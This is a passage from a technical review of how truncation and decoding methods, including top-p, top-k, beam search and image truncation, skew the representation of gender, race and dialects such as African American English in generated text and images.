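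Developers often apply truncation to such generators to make the faces look more realistic. The truncation level runs from 1 (no truncation) down to 0. At a level of 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% of all faces to 0%, and the white share rose. (The table gives a higher starting figure because it leaves out faces that annotators placed in neither group.) The network was the same throughout, so this is decoding bias. The drop is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but finding no Black faces in 1,000 images doesn't prove that the generator could no longer produce them.

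To cover more levels of truncation, Maluleke and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 images at each of eleven settings. The classifier matched the reference labels 84% of the time, so small differences in this part of the study are unreliable, but the overall pattern is clear. In the generator trained on mostly Black faces, truncation instead reduced the share of white faces.

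The researchers distinguish three types of bias. *Data distribution bias* is an imbalance that a generator copies from its training data, as all four generators did without truncation. *Symmetric algorithmic bias* makes an existing imbalance worse whichever group is in the minority, and the researchers put truncation in this category. *Asymmetric algorithmic bias* affects groups unequally in ways that may not depend on their numbers. They give image quality as a possible example, because annotators tended to rate generated white faces as more realistic than generated Black faces. But annotators also preferred white faces in 55.2% of comparisons between real photographs, so the generator may not be the cause.

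Users of truncation want better-looking images, and annotators did prefer faces generated at a truncation level of 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons. But the same level of truncation can make the set as a whole resemble real people less. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports that it raised FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, from about 37 to about 81.

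Despite the shared name, this procedure is quite different from top-p. StyleGAN turns its random numbers into a code *w*, a list of numbers that determines the face. Truncation replaces that code with

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average code and $\psi$ is the truncation level. At 0.5, every code moves halfway to the average, and at 0, every image shows the same average face. Top-p deletes some options and leaves the survivors as they were, but image truncation deletes nothing and changes every face.

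If the codes are points on a line with the average at 0, and annotators see any face beyond 3 as Black, then a level of 0.5 halves each face's distance from the average. A face at 4 moves to 2 and loses that label, and only faces that started beyond 6 keep it. The effect on a group therefore depends on its distance from the average, whereas top-p cuts words by their probability. Groups far from the average are often also less probable, because a large group pulls the average towards itself, but this isn't always so.

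For language models, the study therefore supports the general point that a model can reproduce its training mix faithfully and still lose a minority when someone adjusts the sampling to improve quality. The fall from 4% to 0% doesn't show how much top-p would remove, because one number controls the whole face here, while a story reveals who a character is through many words, each drawn from its own distribution.

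*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar effect in another kind of image generator, diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A setting called guidance controls how strictly the image follows the prompt. With the trained model fixed, low guidance could bring the bias below its level in the training data, and high guidance pushed it above that level. Roos and colleagues also suggest that what the model learned is close to what it produces with a very large number of steps. For ordinary language models, untruncated sampling is a simpler way to see what the model learned.

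### "She" and "her" in translation

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Their main result is about recall, or how often the system wrote a given pronoun where the human translation had it. For translation from German to English, recall of "she" was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search, and recall of "her" was 0.33 and 0.02. Recall of male pronouns was higher with beam search. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

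But the researchers also changed the model. They wanted the two systems to have the same BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. With their fully trained model, beam search scores about 14 points higher than sampling. To bring it down to sampling's 16.2, they paired beam search with a model trained for only a third of an epoch, or about a third of one pass through the training data. The comparison therefore covers only two of the four combinations of model and decoding method.

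| Recall of "she" / "her" | Random sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 0.35 / 0.33 | – |
| Model trained for a third of an epoch | – | 0.04 / 0.02 |

Matching BLEU scores rules out the explanation that the system with worse pronouns translated worse overall, but it introduces another. A barely trained model may not have learned which German words indicate a woman, and may give "he" a high probability wherever a sentence mentions a person. Even sampling from that model might rarely produce "she". The fall from 0.35 to 0.04 mixes model bias with decoding bias, and separating them would require results for the missing cells.

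A second experiment in the same paper does meet the condition. Roberts and colleagues took fully trained models, varied only the decoding, with temperatures from 0 to 1 and beam widths up to 10, and measured the fraction of gendered pronouns that were female. For German to English and French to English, beam search shifted the output towards male pronouns, which were more common in the training data. For English to German, it shifted the output towards the female pronoun *sie*, which is more common because it can also mean "they" or "you". As with the face images, the method favored the option that was already more frequent.

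This experiment is better evidence that decoding itself causes a skew. It does not show that decoding accounts for the whole gap in recall, because we can't tell from a fraction of pronouns how many were correct. Sampling at a temperature of 1 also did well as a baseline, since its word frequencies were about as close to those of human translations as separate sets of human translations were to each other.

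The study used beam search, a much more extreme method than top-p, which it did not test. Suppose a translation model gives "she" a 30% probability and "he" 70% in every ambiguous sentence, and nothing later in the sentence changes which is more likely. Untruncated sampling writes "she" in 30% of the sentences. Top-p at 0.9 does too, because "he" alone doesn't reach the threshold and "she" is therefore kept. Beam search writes "he" every time. The result therefore applies to systems that always choose the most probable text, and it would carry over to top-p only at low thresholds or for pronouns with a much smaller probability.

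### The same test on newer language models

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, applied the test to short stories about people in 60 occupations. Most of their work concerns diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. For one of these, LLaDA, they estimated the model's own distribution by reading its probabilities while every position was still blank. This estimate closely matched the results from untruncated samples.

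In stories about a manager, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to the manager being a woman, but its default decoding procedure produced a woman in only 21% of stories. The model bias was therefore 16 points in favor of women, relative to an equal split, and the decoding bias was 45 points against them, relative to the model's own probability. Someone who saw only the stories would conclude that the model associates managers with men. The manager is an extreme case, but even for occupations where the model was roughly balanced, the default procedure produced a share of women about 14 points below half.

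These tests used top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.5, but Che and colleagues trace much of the skew to other parts of the procedure. At each step, LLaDA draws a token for every blank and keeps the ones with the highest probabilities, so it is more likely to discard a less probable pronoun and draw again. The order in which it fills the blanks separately shifts the results towards men. Models that write from left to right do neither of these things.

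Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, found a similar sensitivity in three diffusion language models. Across 24 combinations of settings, each model's measured social bias changed by more than 40%, and the ranking of the models from least to most biased also changed. Because the study compared the settings with one another and not with each model's own distribution, it shows that decoding affects measured bias, but not how much of any one score decoding explains.

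The ordinary left-to-right model that Che and colleagues used as a reference, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, provides more relevant figures for top-p. With untruncated sampling, 78.6% of its protagonists were women. The share was 80.5% at a temperature of 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, and 81.7% with greedy choice. Measured against an equal split, the model's own bias is 28.6 percentage points, and the lower temperature and top-p together added only 1.9.

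For this model and this kind of story, almost all of the overall skew was there before decoding. Decoding may have added little because most prompts already led to the same gender nearly every time. That would fit with previous research. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that post-training narrows what a model produces. Alternatively, some occupations may have become more female and others more male, so that the shifts canceled out. The overall averages can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't isolate the effect of top-p, because the temperature changed at the same time, and they provide little evidence about outcomes much rarer than a male protagonist, which are the ones truncation is most likely to erase.

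## What the deleted tail contains: errors or legitimate rare language

Truncation would do no harm if it removed only words that no competent writer would use. Its defenders argue that nearly all the words it removes are of this kind, because language models give some probability to words that could not sensibly come next. If they are right, truncated output is closer to real language than untruncated output.

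### The smoothing account

Hewitt, Manning and Liang set out this defense in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They treat the model's next-token distribution as a mixture of two others:

$$P_\theta(x \mid x_{<i}) = \lambda\, P^*(x \mid x_{<i}) + (1-\lambda)\, Q(x \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution, $P^*$ is the true distribution that produced the training text, and $Q$ is a smoothing distribution that gives almost the same probability to every token in the vocabulary. The weight λ varies with the preceding text $x_{<i}$ but stays fairly close to 1. At λ = 0.97, for example, 97% of draws come from $P^*$ and 3% are nearly random tokens from $Q$.

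Training encourages this mixture. For each word in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. Since no model can learn exactly which words are impossible, it scores best by keeping a little probability on every word. This is sensible for predicting text, but a model that writes by sampling will sometimes pick a word that has probability only because of this smoothing.

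Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simpler model, which counts how often each word follows each sequence of four words. It wrote locally coherent text until they mixed in a uniform distribution. It then produced nonsense as soon as it drew a word that its counts did not support, because it had no good estimate of what should follow. For GPT-2, they cite scores on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of machine-written texts resembles human text. Top-p raised the small version's score from 0.589 to 0.878 and the large version's from 0.845 to 0.936.

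LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested more directly how a model distributes probability among sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they built an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, which let them calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on that output and compared the new models' estimates with the exact probabilities.

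The new models gave genuine sentences of the language too little probability, especially the rarest ones. The missing probability went to scrambled sentences rather than common ones. The researchers made the scrambled sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the error but did not eliminate it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* reports a similar result for real English.

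That 2026 study compared the predictions of the language model Pythia-2.8B with people's answers in fill-in-the-blank tests. The model spread its probability too evenly and gave too little to the answers people chose.

These results support the smoothing account. The model gives too much probability to errors in the tail and too little to the legitimate rare sentences there, so a cut based on probability alone is more likely to remove those sentences.

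### Why top-p removes more than smoothing

The smoothing account does not justify top-p in particular. Even if smoothing made up 20% of the distribution, splitting it evenly over 50,000 tokens would give each one only 0.0004%. If a word's probability is much higher than that, most of it must come from real language. In the breakfast example, "congee" had a probability of 3%, thousands of times more than smoothing could add, and top-p at 0.9 still removed it.

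Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p cuts too many words when the model gives one word a very high probability, as it does after "My name". GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a similarly high probability when a document starts with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other person named Donald. Cutting too much can also keep a model repeating itself. The researchers took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. With top-p, GPT-2 Large kept repeating those tokens in 47% of its continuations.

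Their alternative, η-sampling (eta-sampling), removes a token only if its probability is below both a fixed floor and a second floor that falls as the distribution gets flatter. It reduced the looping rate to 26%. In 294 comparisons of long documents, human judges preferred η-sampling 53% of the time and top-p 40% of the time. But a strict cut is sometimes useful. When the prompt was a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while η-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern.

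*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) proves that truncation can remove every impossible token even if the smoothing isn't uniform. Suppose the model always gives a token at least 95% of its true probability. The legitimate tokens then have at least 95% in total, which leaves at most 5% for any impossible token. Deleting every token at or below 5% therefore removes all the impossible ones. In general, if the model gives each token at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability, the safe threshold is $1 - e^{-\delta}$.

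If the model sometimes gives a word only half of its true probability, the guarantee requires a threshold of 50%, which would delete almost everything. Finlayson and colleagues point out that thresholds necessarily discard some legitimate tokens too. When a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one.

None of this work identifies whose language truncation removes. Hewitt and colleagues leave open in their limitations section the question of which types or sources of language these methods disallow without anyone knowing. They warn in their ethics statement that truncation, including their own method, could stop models from mentioning topics or names that are already rare. They also treat the training text as the standard to recover, so their account does not address any bias in that text.

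### Evidence from high temperatures

The newest evidence in favor of truncation comes from experiments that raise the temperature, which moves probability into the tail. Raising it from 1 to 1.3, for example, makes a word that was 500,000 times less likely than the top choice only about 24,000 times less likely.

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, Francesco La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Without truncation, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3. Many more of their responses ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, but wrong answers did not increase.

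La Rosa tried several truncation methods on four of these fragile models at temperature 1.3, and all of them improved accuracy. For every model and task, the best method came within six points of the accuracy at 0.7. This slightly overstates the recovery because he picked the best method after seeing the results, but it shows that most of the lost accuracy came from the tail. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 29 models. At high temperature, methods that kept a small, stable set of candidates lost little or nothing, while methods that let in the tail failed badly.

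The benefit of truncation mostly disappears at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa compared truncation with plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 on six models whose accuracy had held up. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although given the statistical uncertainty it could be as high as 9. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro at 1.0 and regained them with some truncation methods.

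A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own tail unchanged, so for most of these models that tail did little harm. But each question had one correct answer, and La Rosa did not test open-ended writing, where engineers first found truncation necessary. He also measured only accuracy, so the results can't show how much variety truncation removes.

### How often people choose the deleted words

Garcés Arias and colleagues found that about 8% of the tokens in human writing fall outside the nucleus at *p* = 0.9. They tested five models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B, on 5,261 samples of English fiction, Wikipedia articles and news. The result suggests that the tail isn't mostly smoothing, because people would then rarely use the words in it.

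Top-k excluded a similar share with *k* = 50 (8.1%) and much more with *k* = 10 (18.1%). The median token ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but a few ranked so low that the average rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text.

Another analysis of the same texts also covered methods that use a probability floor. The simplest one keeps every token above a fixed probability, such as 0.03%. The exclusion rates for top-p and top-k differ slightly from those above because the two analyses used different setups.

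| Method | Human tokens excluded | Model's probability removed | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 10 | 18.8% | 18% | 10 |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 8.1% | 8% | 50 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.6 | 29.6% | 28% | 7 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% | 86 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% | 211 |
| Fixed floor of 0.03% | 4.2% | 4% | 91 |
| Fixed floor of 0.09% | 6.7% | 6% | 44 |
| η-sampling, floor of at most 0.09% | 5.3% | 5% | 89 |

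The two percentage columns nearly match, so people chose words from the deleted tail about as often as the models predicted. That would be unlikely if the tail were mostly noise. If smoothing accounted for 3 of the 8 percentage points that top-p at 0.9 removes, about 5% of human tokens would have been in the deleted tail, instead of 8.8%.

Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a model can still have errors when the total probabilities match. The model may give the tail the right total but spread it over the wrong words. Errors can also offset each other, because putting too much probability on the top choices leaves too little for the tail, which can hide the excess from smoothing.

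*Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) found that kind of overconfidence in OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, the nucleus at *p* = 0.9 contained the actual next token less than 90% of the time, and the shortfall was greatest where the model was most certain. Smoothing alone would have the opposite effect, because it would put too much probability outside the nucleus. The finding fits the "Donald" example, in which top-p leaves only one option where the model's confidence is least reliable.

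A rough estimate reconciles the two bodies of evidence by suggesting that most of what truncation removes is language people use, but that the small remainder is enough to spoil a long text. For GPT2-XL, top-p at 0.9 excluded 9.2% of human tokens, and it can never remove more than 10% of the probability. If smoothing were the model's only error, the noise it adds would therefore make up less than about 1% of the distribution. But with 0.9% noise, Aboulalaâ's calculation gives only about a 1% chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing a noise token.

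Probability floors look like a better compromise. In each of the five models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found floor settings that excluded 23% to 38% fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping fewer candidates on average. Much of that gain comes from the floors removing less probability. When both methods remove about 4% of the probability, the fixed floor excludes 4.2% of human tokens and top-p excludes 4.7%. The floor's clearer advantage is that it keeps 91 candidates on average instead of 211, which should let in fewer bad ones. The researchers did not have people rate text generated with these floors.

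In the earlier example of twenty minority names at 1% each, a probability floor of 0.03% would keep all twenty, while top-p at 0.9 would keep ten. A floor can still remove names if the probability is split among so many that each falls below it.

The excluded tokens are mainly in content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a separate analysis of 600 texts with three smaller versions of GPT-2, top-k with *k* = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. With *k* = 50, the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. At *k* = 10, top-k also excluded 35.4% of the tokens in proper nouns, which include people's names. This breakdown does not cover top-p or newer models, so the exact rates may not carry over to them.

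### The Word Coverage Score

Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, looked only at less common words. They randomly picked 100 English words ranked 10,000th to 40,000th in frequency on the web, including "crimson", "folly" and "morphine". For each word, they found ten passages containing it in books published before 1919 and gave a model the 256 tokens before the word. They then checked whether truncation would keep the word at that point. A word made of several tokens counted as kept only if truncation kept every token.

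The Word Coverage Score is the share of these cases in which the word survives:

$$\mathrm{WCS}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\sum_{c} R_\theta(w,c),$$

where θ stands for the sampling settings and *N* is the number of word–passage pairs, here 1,000. $R_\theta(w,c)$ is 1 if word *w* survives in passage *c* and 0 if it does not. Untruncated sampling always scores 100%, since it gives every word some probability.

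Awad and colleagues also count "erased" words, which fail in all ten of their passages. The table gives their results at or near each model's recommended settings. The last column is a simple calculation of how many words would fail all ten times by chance if every word had the same probability of surviving in any passage.

| Model | Settings | Word Coverage Score | Words "erased" | Expected by chance |
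|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | *p* = 0.9, *T* = 0.7 | 23.0% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, before post-training | *p* = 0.95, *k* = 64, *T* = 1 | 17.3% | 22% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | *p* = 0.95, *T* = 0.7 | 16.0% | 37% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | *p* = 0.8, *k* = 20, *T* = 0.7 | 14.4% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | *p* = 0.8, *k* = 20, *T* = 0.7 | 12.4% | 48% | 27% |
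| Gemma-4-E4B, after post-training | *p* = 0.95, *k* = 64, *T* = 1 | 5.9% | 57% | 54% |

The low scores mean that in at least three quarters of the cases, the model could not have written the word the author used. That share is far higher than the exclusion rates of 8% to 18%, mainly because the test covers only fairly rare words, whereas ordinary text is full of easily predicted tokens like "the". The old-fashioned prose and the low temperatures in most rows probably contribute too.

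Ten passages are too few to show that words have been "erased." The post-trained Gemma model has the highest figure, but chance alone would produce nearly all of it. Tests with more passages would find some of these words reachable. The figures for Llama and Qwen are well above chance, so some words are much harder to reach than others in those models.

The score also counts a word as lost whether the model gave it a probability of 3% or one in a million, even though removing the less likely word barely changes what readers see. Nor does the score detect when a word survives truncation but is still much rarer in the output than in human writing.

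The two Gemma rows use identical settings, so the drop from 17.3% to 5.9% comes from post-training. It gave these words less probability, so the same cutoff removed more of them. That model is an extreme case, since post-training lowered the average score only from 29.0% to 27.7% across all the pairs and settings that Awad and colleagues tested. Those settings included min-p, which sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token.

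### No breakdown by social group

Both studies show that truncation removes legitimate words, but neither shows that it removes more of them from text by or about minority groups. Garcés Arias and colleagues break down their results by text type and part of speech, and Awad and colleagues by word and model. Neither team recorded the social group of the writers or of the people in the texts, and both used only English.

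Guessing the missing result would be risky because, even among the three types of text, the one that loses most depends on the method. Top-k with *k* = 10 excluded more of the Wikipedia articles than of the news reports (20.4% against 15.7%), while top-p at 0.9 excluded slightly more of the news (8.7% against 7.9%). Similarly, the group that loses the most words under one method could lose fewer than other groups under another.

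*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than Standard American English, which gives some reason to expect a difference for dialects. Researchers could measure it with existing methods, because an exclusion rate requires only human writing and a model whose probabilities are visible. They could calculate the rate for each group of writers and compare it with the probability the model gave to the deleted words in the same passages. If a group's writers chose deleted words more often than the model predicted, the model was underrating their language even before truncation.

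## Dialects and non-standard language

There is strong evidence that language models give dialect forms a lower probability than their standard equivalents. Truncation removes low-probability tokens, so it may remove dialect forms more often than standard ones. This is not certain, because whether top-p keeps a token also depends on the rest of the distribution.

Most of the relevant research is about African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English also called AAVE or AAL in some papers. It has over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026). Its features include habitual *be* ("he be working" means he works regularly), copula deletion, which leaves out a form of *to be* ("she fun"), and negative concord, which uses several negative words to express a single negation ("I don't never have no problems").

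### Do models give dialect a lower probability?

African American English (AAE) is rare in the text that models learn from. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, cite an estimate that it appears in 0.07% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages. In an early test of how well models predict AAE, they took 346 AAE texts, had AAE speakers rewrite each one in standard English, and hid phrases for the models to fill in. For verb phrases, where many of AAE's distinctive features occur, GPT-3's perplexity was 39% higher on AAE than on standard English. The gap was 19% for noun phrases, and for randomly chosen phrases GPT-3 did slightly better on AAE.

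*The Dialect Tax* measured the gap in nine newer base models (models before post-training) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 1,200 reasoning problems in both standard English and AAE. All nine models had a higher loss on the AAE versions. The difference averaged 0.56 nats per token and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across models.

The loss is the training penalty described earlier, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Adding 0.56 nats to the loss multiplies the probability by *e* to the power of −0.56, or about 0.57, so a typical token in the AAE text had a probability about 43% lower than a typical one in the matched standard text.

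The gap between dialect and standard text is larger for tweets than for reasoning problems, which are not much like conversation. The table shows the median ratio of a dialect text's perplexity to that of its standard version, across a wider set of models.

| Dialect | Type of text | Perplexity relative to standard English |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | Reasoning problems | 1.65 |
| AAE | Tweets | 2.89 |
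| AAE | Standard text converted by rules | 3.13 |
| Singaporean English | Standard text converted by rules | 4.92 |
| Indian English | Standard text converted by rules | 3.99 |
| Appalachian English | Standard text converted by rules | 2.10 |
| Chicano English | Standard text converted by rules | 1.46 |

The first two rows are the most reliable because people wrote both versions, while automatic rules can produce combinations of features that no speaker would use. For comparison, replacing 5% of the characters in the standard reasoning problems with random ones raised perplexity by a factor of 1.36, so AAE was harder for the models to predict than text with frequent typing errors.

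However, perplexity per token depends on more than rarity. French translations of the tweets had only about a third of the perplexity of the standard English versions, probably because translation software produces tidy text and French words split into more tokens, some of them easy to predict.

Wu and colleagues found that six post-trained models all gave standard English continuations a lower perplexity than AAE ones, even after an AAE opening. They took 17,479 tweets from a collection of AAE, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each one in standard English, and split both versions into an opening and a continuation. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, the perplexity of AAE continuations was 2.4 to 5.1 times that of standard ones. Negative concord was associated with the strongest preference for standard English.

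These ratios probably overstate the effect of dialect, since a language model wrote the standard versions and its wording is likely to be predictable to other models. Results were also less consistent when Wu and colleagues had the models choose between the two continuations. After an AAE opening, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time on the separate test set. Still, the perplexity gap was in the same direction in both studies, across 15 tests of different models and with different kinds of text.

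### Why a lower probability doesn't guarantee deletion

The gap of 0.56 nats shows that AAE is harder to predict, but not that more of it falls outside the nucleus. Suppose a model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each in a standard text, and four possible next words 25% each in an AAE text. Whichever word the writer chooses, the loss is 0.69 nats in the standard text and 1.39 in the AAE text. That gap is larger than the study's, yet top-p at 0.9 keeps all the possible words in both cases.

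*The Dialect Tax* contains evidence that AAE flattens the next-token distribution. Compared with standard input, AAE input raised entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more options, by 0.29 nats on average. A flatter distribution usually has a larger nucleus, so a lower-probability word may still be inside it.

If people's words followed the model's distribution exactly, average loss would equal average entropy, and top-p at 0.9 would exclude no more than 10% of tokens in any dialect. For African American English, loss rises by 0.27 nats more than entropy, which suggests that models assign too little probability to the words its speakers choose. But this difference is only a rough estimate, because the loss figure comes from base models and the entropy figure from their post-trained versions. The affected words may also still be likely enough to survive truncation.

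Average figures also hide differences between dialect features. A feature marked by one particular word can survive where another feature with a higher total probability disappears. Take the opening "On weekends my brother", with these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Model's probability | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | Top-p, *p* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 60% | 65.2% | 68.2% |
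| was | 20% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| has | 8% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| be (habitual *be*) | 4% | 4.3% | 0 |
| twenty words such as "working" and "tired" (copula deletion) | 6% in total, 0.3% each | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 2% | 0 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.9, truncation keeps habitual *be* and slightly raises its probability. It removes copula deletion, which was more likely overall, because that probability is spread over many words, as with the minority names in the earlier example. If truncation were the main influence on how models write AAE, copula deletion should be reduced more than features with a common marker, such as *ain't*.

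Spelling creates a similar problem for dialects with no agreed written form. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, discuss South Tyrolean German, which about 300,000 people in northern Italy use as their main everyday language. If writers spell a word in several ways, a model splits the word's probability among the spellings, so each one is more likely to fall below the cutoff.

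Unfamiliar spellings also split into more tokens because the software that divides text into tokens is trained mostly on standard text. Platzgummer and colleagues explain that it may break a dialect word into five or six fragments where the English equivalent is a single token. Truncation can then block the word at any of those fragments. If each of five fragments had an independent 90% chance of being in the nucleus, all five would be in it 59% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller because later fragments are often easy to predict from earlier ones. For AAE, the splitting is mild, averaging 0.07 extra tokens per word in the tweets that *The Dialect Tax* examined.

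Truncation can also help a dialect, because it removes whatever is unlikely in the context. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) is about models that slip into a language the user did not ask for. In one of its examples, the candidates for the next word are three English words and the Chinese word for "fox", and lowering *p* from 0.75 to 0.7 removes the Chinese word. Similarly, if a model had fully adapted to AAE, the standard form would be unlikely and truncation would remove it. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models seldom adapt that far.

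### How much dialect models produce

Early studies of African American English (AAE) and text generation did not count dialect features in the output. In *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the openings of 2,019 AAE tweets and of standard English versions written by crowdworkers. They mainly compared the sentiment of the continuations. They also asked people which continuation was better, and 54.5% chose the one that followed standard English, while 32.8% chose the one that followed AAE. They did not report their decoding settings. Deas and colleagues asked models to translate between AAE and standard English, and human judges found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched the intended variety better when they wrote standard English. These models were run only at a temperature of 0.7, so the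 result doesn't show how much of the bias comes from decoding and how much from the models themselves.

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, counted dialect features in text written by language models. They took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. They chose interviews by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well, since people may use less dialect with a stranger. The models read each excerpt and a short summary of what the next turn should say, then wrote that turn. The instructions did not mention dialect. Each excerpt was completed 50 times by each model, giving 5,000 turns per model. They then used a classifier to find five AAE features in these turns and in the 100 turns the real speakers had said.

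| Writer of the next turn | Turns with at least one AAE feature |
|---|---|
| Human speakers | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.0% |

The models produced features of African American English (AAE) about a third to half as often as the speakers did. In a separate test, reasoning made Gemini much better at recognizing these features, but Gemini with reasoning also produced the fewest of them when writing. Failure to recognize the dialect therefore doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

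With only 100 human turns, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 8.5% to 22% for the true human rate, so the shortfall is probably real but its size is uncertain. The classifier also misses some cases. In a test on human speech, it found 70% of the cases where a feature was present, averaged over the five features, and it may do better or worse on machine-written text. The summaries may also have contributed to the shortfall, since another language model drafted them and the published example is in standard English, which could have made the next turn more standard.

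Top-p truncation does not explain the shortfall, because De Timmerman and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to 1.0, and top-p removes no tokens at that value. They do not mention top-k, so a default limit on the companies' servers could have removed some tokens. If it did not, the shortfall is model bias, and a product that applied top-p at 0.9 to the same models would start from output that already had too little AAE.

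The results also give some idea of what truncation might add. For two of the three model settings, the features were concentrated in a minority of conversations. Depending on the setting, 44 to 63 of the 100 conversations had no detected feature in any of the 50 attempts. AAE may still have been possible in those conversations, since 50 attempts can easily miss a rare feature. Where features appeared, they typically did so in only two to four of the 50 attempts. If such a rare feature depends on a single word, top-p could remove it entirely. In a handful of conversations, 46 to 49 of the 50 attempts had a feature, so truncation would be more likely to remove the standard alternative.

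The cause of the bias within the models is less clear. De Timmerman and colleagues suspect both the training data and post-training, and they point to evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, give standard English higher scores. But *The Dialect Tax* found that ten reward models, on average, scored standard English higher in programming problems and AAE higher in logic and planning problems. All of these effects were small.

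Whether a chatbot should use more AAE is also debatable. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which AAE speakers rated chatbots less favorably as the density of AAE features in the chatbots' replies rose. The case for harm is stronger when a model continues or edits a person's writing because, as Wu and colleagues argue, a preference for standard English then replaces the writer's voice.

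### When the user asks for dialect

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write interviews in the voice of an African American speaker and tweets in AAE, then compared the results with real interviews and tweets. They found a much more irregular pattern than truncation would predict. If truncation were the main reason for the shortfall, models should underuse most dialect features fairly consistently. The table gives the number of sentences with each feature per 10,000 sentences.

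| Feature and type of text | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ain't*, interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| *Ain't*, tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual *be*, interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual *be*, tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

Most of the figures are below the human rate, but Llama used *ain't* more than three times as often as people did in tweets, and GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* twice as often. Top-p at 0.9 can raise a token's probability by no more than about 11% in one step. Repeated use could add to this, but a tripling suggests that the model itself learned a stereotyped version of the dialect. A single model's usage also varied greatly with the type of text. GPT-4o mini regularly wrote *ain't* in tweets but almost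 never in interviews.

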